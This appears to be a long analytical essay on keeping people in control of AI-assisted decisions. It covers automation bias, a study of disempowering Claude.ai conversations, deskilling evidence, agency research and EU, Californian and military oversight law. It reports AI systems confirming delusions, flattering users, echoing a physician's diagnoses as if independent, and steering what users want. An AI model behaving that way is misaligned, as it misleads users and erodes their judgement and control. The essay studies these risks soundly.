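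The trial tested both aids together, so the traffic light may not account for all of the effect. Machines also produced the traffic light, and they might share ChatGPT's mistakes. Still, it showed the physicians which answers to question, which a general warning about AI can't do. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check independently, and the system's own explanations sometimes make them trust wrong answers more. A housing officer who has a claimant's payslips is therefore better able to check the claimant's risk score than one who has a long explanation of it.

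In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if people form their own view before they see the machine's, which might be expected to make their judgment more independent. The 70 American physicians in the trial scored 85 per cent when they saw a customised GPT-4's opinion first, 82 per cent when they saw it second, and 75 per cent without AI. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

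This result counts against a rule that the person should always form an opinion before seeing the AI's, but it comes from cases where the AI did well. Seeing the AI's opinion early does little harm if that opinion is right. The advice in the trial contained no deliberate errors, so the trial can't show which order would help people catch mistakes.

The study did show that the AI could copy the physicians. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician went first, but only 3 per cent of the time when GPT-4 went first. A physician who took this agreement as confirmation would often be relying on a repetition of her own opinion. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should withhold the physician's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

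A reviewer also has to be able to refuse without suffering for it. Someone whose manager rates her on speed may hold a full bit of power over each decision and still approve nearly everything. There is less evidence for protecting refusal than for the other arrangements, because few experiments put anyone's job at risk. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick came fairly close in a laboratory study published in 2000, in which people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than others. This suggests that it matters what managers hold reviewers accountable for, but it doesn't show what happens to a reviewer who keeps refusing.

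Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

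## Whether people keep the capacity to judge for themselves

The power to refuse a machine's suggestion is of little use to someone who can't tell whether the suggestion is good. People who use AI every day might lose some of that ability, either because the AI changes what they believe and want or because they stop practising the skills they use to judge. They would then lose personal agency even if nobody took any power away from them.

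### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot on the consumer site Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and one of the three colleagues worked at Anthropic.

They call a person disempowered in a situation if she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that don't reflect her own values, or acts against those values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or press her to rank economic needs above wildlife, which isn't her real view. It might also draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

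A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects. Severe cases looked like this:

- **Distorted beliefs:** The chatbot confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or invents facts.
- **Distorted value judgements:** The user routinely lets the chatbot decide what is right and wrong.
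- **Distorted actions:** The user hands over many decisions in several areas of her life.

One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a lenient test, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of three of the four ratings.

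The most common kind of severe potential was for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. The definitions account for part of this gap, since fixing a program rarely involves anyone's values.

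In some conversations about romance, users asked 50 or 100 times what to say next. The chatbot supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying, and the users seem to have sent the messages almost unchanged. A man who passes a chatbot's words to his girlfriend and her answers back to the chatbot is acting much like a relay between them. Sharma and colleagues warn that, at the extreme, people could become "substrates" through which AI lives.

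### What one in a thousand means

At the measured rate of 0.076 per cent, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would have 760 severe cases a day. If the rate were one in a thousand, it would have 1,000 a day, or 365,000 a year.

Severe cases probably don't occur at random. If they did, at a rate of one in a thousand conversations, someone who had one conversation a day would have about a 31 per cent chance of at least one severe case in a year. Sharma and colleagues couldn't link conversations by the same person, so 1,000 cases might come from 1,000 people or from a much smaller number who come back several times a day.

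False alarms also matter a great deal when cases are this rare. If the rating model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about 500 of the 760 daily cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

Potential for harm is also not the same as actual harm. A doctor strongly influences what a patient believes about her illness and which treatments she can get, but this doesn't harm her if the doctor acts as she would want. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, with a typical remark about a message it had drafted being "it wasn't me".

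These figures may be too low, because people who regret a decision don't always return to tell the chatbot. However, some of these users might have believed or done the same things without the chatbot, and the study has no comparison group of people who took their troubles to a friend or kept them to themselves.

### Why ratings may not reveal the problem

Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all the increase.

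People who rate their conversations aren't typical users, though, and the kind of person who rates them may have changed. For example, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have complained about them, and personal conversations would have made up more of the remaining rated conversations. New Claude models came out at about the time of the rise, but the rise took several months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it.

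Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted and then regretted it. Ratings therefore seem to reflect this kind of harm only once the user has noticed it.

This matters because companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a "preference model", a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. So in this test, this part of Anthropic's training neither created nor corrected the problem.

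### Finding growths without the AI

People may also lose skills they no longer use. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unassisted examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

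The AI may not have caused all of this. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the patients different in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months; they may just have changed their habits.

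A newer Norwegian trial supports that suggestion. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Polish study counted examinations that found an adenoma, while the Norwegian trial counted those that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

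| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear gain or loss in either group once the AI was removed. However, the less experienced doctors' two unassisted phases were about 17 months apart on average, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of these doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

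The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore think the Polish decline may disappear after the AI is removed. If so, the doctors' underlying skill may be intact, but the decline would still affect patients seen on days when the system is off.

The Polish rate with AI is also puzzling, since AI should have raised detection above 28.4 per cent. Perhaps the doctors looked less carefully even with AI, or the patients or clinics had changed. The difference could also be due to chance.

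### Learning with the answers to hand

These doctors had learned to examine a bowel before they used the AI, but a student who always has AI might never learn the skill.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues of roughly 1,000 secondary-school students, some of whom had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48 per cent better in practice than students without access, but 17 per cent worse in an exam that everyone took without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm.

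Even brief use of an AI assistant can affect how people work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, and about half had an assistant that would give them the solution if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The group that had the assistant did worse and persisted less. The others had just practised on 15 problems by themselves, so their improvement may explain at least part of the difference.

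In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) let people choose when to ask for help with logic puzzles and varied the cost of asking. People asked more often when help cost less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their earlier scores had overstated their ability. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, which could explain this result. But after accounting for each person's estimated starting ability, Wu and colleagues still found that those who did more of the reasoning themselves tended to improve more.

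Some experiments find no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less-educated people who had used AI for a task did modestly better in a follow-up exercise without it. More-educated people gained 0.071 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The follow-up came straight after the task and didn't require the same skills, so it shows no short-term harm but doesn't show lasting learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that detected no later loss or benefit.

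The experiments are probably consistent with one another if the AI's effect depends on whether it replaces a person's reasoning or supports it. They mostly concern tasks with right answers rather than matters such as quarrels. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study of real quarrels by Cheng and colleagues, in which people became less willing to make up after dealing with an AI that flattered them. This suggests that AI can affect personal decisions as well as test scores, though it doesn't show that people lost the ability to judge a quarrel.

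### Feeling in control

Someone whose judgement was getting worse might not notice, because people can feel in control without being in control. Psychologists call this feeling of control the sense of agency. They can ask people to rate it, but people may give the answer they think is expected, so psychologists also use an indirect measure called intentional binding.

In a 2002 experiment, Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras had people press a key whenever they liked while watching a fast-moving clock hand. A tone sounded a quarter of a second after the press. People then reported where the hand had been at the press or at the tone. They judged the press to be about 15 milliseconds later, and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, than when either happened alone. The press and the tone therefore seemed about 61 milliseconds closer together. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made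 the finger twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart.

Automation can weaken this effect. Bruno Berberian and colleagues found in 2012 that people in a flight simulator showed less binding, and said they felt less in control, as the autopilot took over more of the work of avoiding obstacles. Also in 2012, David Coyle and colleagues had a computer help people move a pointer to a target. People lost some of their sense of agency when the help was strong, but not when it was mild.

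Binding may not measure agency at all. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found a similar effect in people who merely watched a virtual hand press a button. Binding may partly reflect the belief that one event caused another, whoever was responsible.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) explains how the feeling of being in control can mislead. On one theory, the brain predicts the result of an action, and a person feels in control if the actual result matches. From this match, she can tell that she moved her own arm, but not who gave her the idea of moving it.

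A 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley shows how this can happen. Two people moved a pointer together over a board of small pictures, and one of them was secretly working for the researchers. When the accomplice forced a stop on a picture, such as a swan, the other person felt more strongly that she had meant to stop there if she had just heard the word "swan" through her headphones.

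People can also have more control than they feel they have. A driver may feel less in control when her anti-lock brakes shudder, even though they are helping her steer. How people feel about an AI system is therefore weak evidence of how much control they have over what they do with it.

### How an obedient system could deplete agency

Mitelut and colleagues use this gap to argue against a common goal of AI safety research, which is to build "intent-aligned" systems that do what their users want or would approve of. Such a system can please its user by getting better at providing what she wants, or by leading her to want things that are easier to provide. If it learns from her approval, both count as success, and the second may be simpler. The system can change what she wants without lying to her or seeking power.

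Suppose a man asks an assistant every Friday to suggest an evening out. He tends to like the films it picks, so it suggests more films. He learns a lot about film, hears less and less about concerts, and after two years asks only which films are showing. The assistant has done what he asked every time, and he would say that he chose every film himself.

In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, an AI system changed people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences on them. The simulations assume that a recommendation changes how much a person values an option, so they show what such an effect could lead to but not how strong it is in real people.

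Mitelut and colleagues define agency by the worthwhile goals that remain open to a person. Her total agency is

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

where f(g) is the value of a goal, taking into account her ability to achieve it. They want AI systems to consider their effect on this total as well as the user's approval. To stop a large gain in one goal from justifying the loss of others, they multiply the value of any goal that has shrunk by a factor, ζ. Here is an invented example with three goals and ζ set at 0.5:

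| | Value of the three goals | Plain total | Total with ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 15 |
| After advice that shrinks two goals | 12, 2, 2 | 16 | 14 |
| After advice that destroys two goals | 16, 0, 0 | 16 | 16 |

With ζ, the system would avoid the advice that shrinks two goals, since 14 is less than 15. But it would accept the advice that destroys them, because halving a goal that is already at zero subtracts nothing. This can't be what Mitelut and colleagues intended. Subtracting half a point for every point lost would work better, since the two kinds of advice would then score 13 and 11, both below 15.

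It is harder to say who should set the values. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to do more of the evaluating, because people may not notice that they are losing agency. But a system would then decide which of a person's options to protect, perhaps against her wishes, and so take away some of her agency. As a practical start, Mitelut and colleagues suggest checking advice against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would be less intrusive, but it would not help the man who stopped hearing about concerts.

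### The case for delegating

A defender of obedient systems can reply that people give up options whenever they choose anything, and that delegating some choices leaves more time for others. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. For example, a woman who lets software fill in her tax return and spends the evening teaching her daughter chess makes more decisions about something she cares about.

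Sharma and colleagues accept part of this. In their view, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered, and deferring to someone else isn't bad in itself. Losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values.

This reply is good for tax and navigation but less convincing for relationships, where the Claude.ai study found the most disempowerment potential. Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether she should leave her husband is handing over the kind of choice that delegation was supposed to leave her free to make. But a shy person might use the same chatbot to find words for something she had long wanted to say.

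Delegation also works better if a person can still judge the results and take the work back. Someone who has never learned to write a letter can't easily tell whether her assistant's letter sounds like her.

### What several years of evidence could show

If the defenders of delegation are right, people who use AI for years should put more time and thought into the choices they say matter most to them, and become no worse at making them. The view of Mitelut and colleagues implies instead that people's interests and options should narrow while they go on feeling satisfied and in control. Asking users whether they are happy with their AI therefore can't show which view is right.

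Few existing datasets on AI use cover many people and also measure learning well. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use cover millions of conversations but not what people learned, while experiments that measure learning have had at most about a thousand participants. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* comes closer, following a commercial learning platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It found that AI reduced the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. But nobody assigned the students to use AI, so the result depends on comparing kinds of problems that AI affects differently.

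A better study would randomly assign several thousand people to different assistants for several years. One assistant might give advice immediately, while another first asked what the person thought and cared about. At the start, participants would say which decisions they most wanted to make for themselves. The researchers would test them without AI from time to time, have the assistants give some bad advice about imaginary cases, and record how participants used the time they saved. A year after each important decision, the researchers would ask whether the person still stood by it.

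Some participants should also stop using AI for a few months, as the Norwegian doctors did, to test whether any lost ability comes back. Few people would agree to do without AI for the whole study, so the main comparison would probably have to be between the assistants.

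## Whether law can keep people in control

People can't use their good judgement if a company leaves them out of the decision. Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring a person somewhere in the process, including in rules on credit, work and weapons. The rules differ a good deal on what that person must do, and some of the most detailed ones don't yet apply in most of Europe.

### Decisions based only on software

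The broadest rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. A company may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed to it, or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

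European data protection authorities have said that companies can't get round the rule by having an employee click "confirm" so that a decision no longer rests "solely" on software. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An appeal court in Amsterdam took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had cut off because it suspected them of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic.

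The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only a general account, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision. Without this ruling, the applicant would have had nobody to question, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything.

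This reasoning could matter to anyone whose job is to approve what a machine proposes. If a benefits officer almost always follows a risk score, a court might treat the score as the decision even though the officer signed the letter. But the Court didn't define "strongly", and its case concerned a score that one company supplied to another. National courts will have to decide whether the ruling applies when a single agency both produces and uses the score.

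Article 22 may also change. The European Commission has proposed a rewording that would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. A company could then call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes that an early draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop this change. The Council has since agreed its position on the wider package, but it can't start negotiating until the European Parliament agrees one too, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present wording still applies.

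### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The GDPR specifies when a company must involve a person, but includes very little about what that person needs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess claims for benefits. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the supplier to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

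Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but awareness is a weak remedy, since experiments suggest that even training doesn't reliably prevent the bias. The article sets no minimum time for each case and no share of errors that an overseer has to catch. It deals fairly well with power and knowledge, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. It does much less to address motives, because an employer could comply with every line of it and still reward overseers for speed.

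The strictest part of Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The two would probably make some of the same mistakes, because both would be looking at the same two similar faces. If each wrongly accepted one false match in ten, both would probably accept more than the one in a hundred expected if their mistakes were unrelated. National or EU law can also set the rule aside as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the main uses of the technology.

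None of this binds anyone yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments it adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

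### A courier's suspended account

People who find work through apps have more detailed rights, at least on paper, under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) point out in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that these workers can lose their income overnight when an app cuts them off.

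Suppose a courier in Turin delivers meals for an app. One Friday evening, her old phone records her in two places within a minute. The app's software flags her account as lent to somebody else, which the company's terms forbid, and locks her out. Suppose also that Italy's new law follows the directive closely.

By her first working day, the company should have given her a plain written account of what this software monitors, which factors count most in its decisions, and the grounds for suspending an account. It should have given a fuller version to her union or other representatives, and the authorities can ask for one.

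The lockout itself breaks the rules, because only a human may decide to suspend an account. The software could have flagged the courier for an employee to review. That employee would then have had to give her written reasons by the time the suspension took effect. The company must also provide a contact person who can discuss the facts with her, so she could tell that person about the phone.

If she asks for a review, the company must send a written answer with proper reasons within two weeks. Its overseers must have the authority to override the software, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for using it. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't give reviewers this protection. However, the directive doesn't require the reviewer to be a different person from the one who approved the suspension.

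A reviewer can reopen the courier's account if they believe her. If the suspension infringed her rights, the company must reverse it within two weeks of the original decision, or compensate her if it can't. It must also prevent a repeat by changing the software or, if necessary, no longer using it. But this duty falls on the company, and the reviewer may restore many accounts without having any power to change the rule that locks them.

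The two deadlines can also conflict. If the courier asks for a review on the tenth day, the answer may not come until the 24th, although the company should have reversed a wrongful suspension by the 14th. Even two weeks is a long time for someone with no savings. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. At that rate, a two-week suspension would cost a courier up to about €500.

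If the company refuses to help, her union can take the case to court for her, and the court can order the company to disclose its evidence. Fines can reach the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the article on explanations and reviews excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under an older EU regulation on online platforms. That regulation has its own rules on suspensions, but the EU is considering repealing parts of it.

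The courier's position would be different without the directive:

| | GDPR, in force across the EU | Platform Work Directive, once in national law | AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May software suspend her by itself? | Only under an exception, such as necessity for a contract | No | The Act doesn't forbid it, but a person must be able to override the software |
| What explanation can she get? | On request, how the software reached its decision | Written reasons by the day the suspension starts | On request, the part that the AI played |
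| How soon must the company respond to a challenge? | Normally within a month | Within two weeks | It sets no deadline for a review |
| Must the company prevent a repeat? | No specific duty | Yes, by changing or dropping the software if necessary | The supplier must correct a system that breaches the Act |

### Four countries out of 27

An EU regulation such as the GDPR applies directly, but a directive needs a national law to carry it out. All but four EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for the Platform Work Directive, Stawiska reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

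The other 23 were at very different stages. 444's Hungarian report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) adds that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch.

This matters in practice because the EU Court has long held that a person can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has put it into national law. If the courier lived in Munich instead of Turin, she could rely on the GDPR, but she couldn't hold the company to the two-week deadline. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms.

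On deadline day the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports. The Commission can also take them to court. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for being late to implement a directive on whistle-blowers. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, told the news site EUobserver that the delays were neither surprising nor dramatic, especially in countries with elections. She was more worried that Czechia would use the new law as a "Trojan horse" to weaken protections in other industries. The directive forbids using it as an excuse to lower platform workers' protection, but doesn't extend that safeguard to other workers.

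It also doesn't cover most workers managed by software. A warehouse that employs its staff in the ordinary way isn't a platform, even if a program sets their pace and issues their warnings.

### California's rule on dismissals

California, by contrast, has protected ordinary employees but not platform workers. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use the result if that person can't. The employee then receives a written notice and may ask for a description of their own data.

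Corroborating is a defined task, which is an improvement on just being present. But the reviewer may use the same data as the software. If a warehouse worker's scanner stops recording for an hour, the software reports that she was idle, and the scanner's log shows no activity for that hour. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to speak to the worker or her supervisor, which the Act allows but does not require.

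"Primarily" is another weak point, because the Act doesn't define it, and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over its meaning. The Act makes this gap somewhat harder to exploit by putting the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone shows that an automated system played a part in the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

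The civil penalty is only $500 per violation. A warehouse that dismissed 300 people a year this way, about as many as Amazon's Baltimore warehouse did, would face $150,000 in penalties if each dismissal counted as one violation. That may be less than it would cost to review the cases properly, although the state can also seek damages for workers.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments as well as dismissals, and independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports that Newsom objected to making businesses send notices about even the most innocuous tools. The new Act left out the protections for gig workers, so a Los Angeles courier whom an app company classifies as a contractor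 would probably gain nothing from it. The word "deactivation" remains in one clause about evidence, perhaps left over from a broader draft.

### Human judgement over weapons

These civilian rules do not cover the military, and the AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes. The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the armed forces use them.

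The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy any tank they find in a certain valley over the next two hours. She has checked that no civilians live there and understands how the drones recognise a tank. This could be enough under the American wording. Many supporters of "meaningful human control" would ask for more. Some might want a shorter period, so that less can change on the ground. Others might want a way to call the drones back or a person to confirm each target.

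American officials have argued that "control" is the wrong test, because a soldier can aim a gun by hand and still hit the wrong building, while automatic guidance may carry out a commander's intention more accurately. That is true, but requiring "appropriate" human judgement instead leaves each army to decide how much is enough. China has proposed banning only weapons that would act without any human control and that nobody could stop once launched. Few armies would want such weapons, so the ban would not cover most of the disputed systems.

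States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions need consensus, so any country can block them. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, adds that some formal sessions had been cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure.

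On 21 November, the parties agreed to draw up an "instrument" on autonomous weapons within two years. The experts who draft it will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest.

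In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee, so supporters could write a treaty elsewhere. States did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. A treaty without them could still discourage other countries from buying such weapons, but it wouldn't keep people in control of the largest arsenals.

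### Whether oversight duties protect bad systems

Almost all these rules assume that a person improves the system she oversees. Ben Green of the University of Michigan disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials were free to disagree with the software, and some required officials' involvement to be "meaningful". He found that most of the policies relied on people to do things that research suggests they can't do well, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong.

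Green's more serious charge is that these policies make matters worse. A government that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can make it seem more trustworthy than it is by assuring the public that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can both blame the official. Elish described how such blame can fall on an operator after an accident, and Green argues that a law can put the official in that position in advance.

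Evidence from reviewers since 2022 mostly supports his premise. People who were supposed to stop an AI agent's dangerous commands missed most of them, and Spanish police officers very rarely changed a risk score. But this doesn't show that the duties do more harm than good, because that depends on what governments would do without them, and some would run the same software with nobody watching. A duty also gives courts something to enforce. The drivers in Amsterdam could challenge Uber's symbolic reviewers because the law required real ones.

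Green wants "institutional" oversight before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public and its representatives would then review this case and could reject it. Such a process might well have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme, whose faulty arithmetic an outside statistician could have found in an afternoon. It would be slower, though, and a government with a large majority might approve a bad system anyway.

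### Giving the person a defined job

The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price would keep a person involved but want lawmakers to state what purpose that person serves. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they criticise the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The combination can also fail in ways that neither would alone, for example when the machine hands over control to a person who hasn't been following what it was doing.

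They list several jobs that a law might have in mind. In the courier's case, a person could:

- correct the software's mistakes;
- explain the decision to the courier;
- treat her with respect by hearing her out;
- take responsibility for the outcome;
- slow the process down, so that the company can't suspend thousands of people at once.

These jobs need different arrangements. Someone who corrects mistakes needs evidence that the software didn't have. Someone who is there to listen needs time and patience, and may do the job well without ever changing a decision. Someone who is there to slow things down fails at the job if she becomes efficient. If a law requires only "human involvement", a company can pick the cheapest of these jobs and claim credit for all of them.

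The Platform Work Directive does better than most laws by this standard. It separates the contact person, who explains, from the overseers, who can override the software, and it requires a human to make the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act aims to reduce risks to health, safety and rights, which mainly means correcting mistakes, and it leaves the supplier and the user to work out how to do this.

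Crootof, Kaminski and Price point to older industries, including railways and nuclear power, where regulators look at the person and the machine together. A railway regulator requires a driver in the cab, but also limits her hours, tests her eyesight and checks that she can see the signals.

### Proof before use

Even if the law clearly states what human overseers must do, that doesn't show that anyone can do it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how regulators could check compliance with Article 14. The cheapest way is a checklist, which might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseers have attended a course. The most expensive is an experiment that measures whether the overseers reduce the harm.

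The delivery company could run such an experiment by planting wrongful suspensions among its reviewers' normal cases. Suppose the law required reviewers to catch at least 80 per cent of them. If they caught 9 of 10 planted suspensions, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent, which is too wide a range to show that they met the requirement. If they caught 88 of 100, the range would be about 80 to 93 per cent, and they would narrowly pass.

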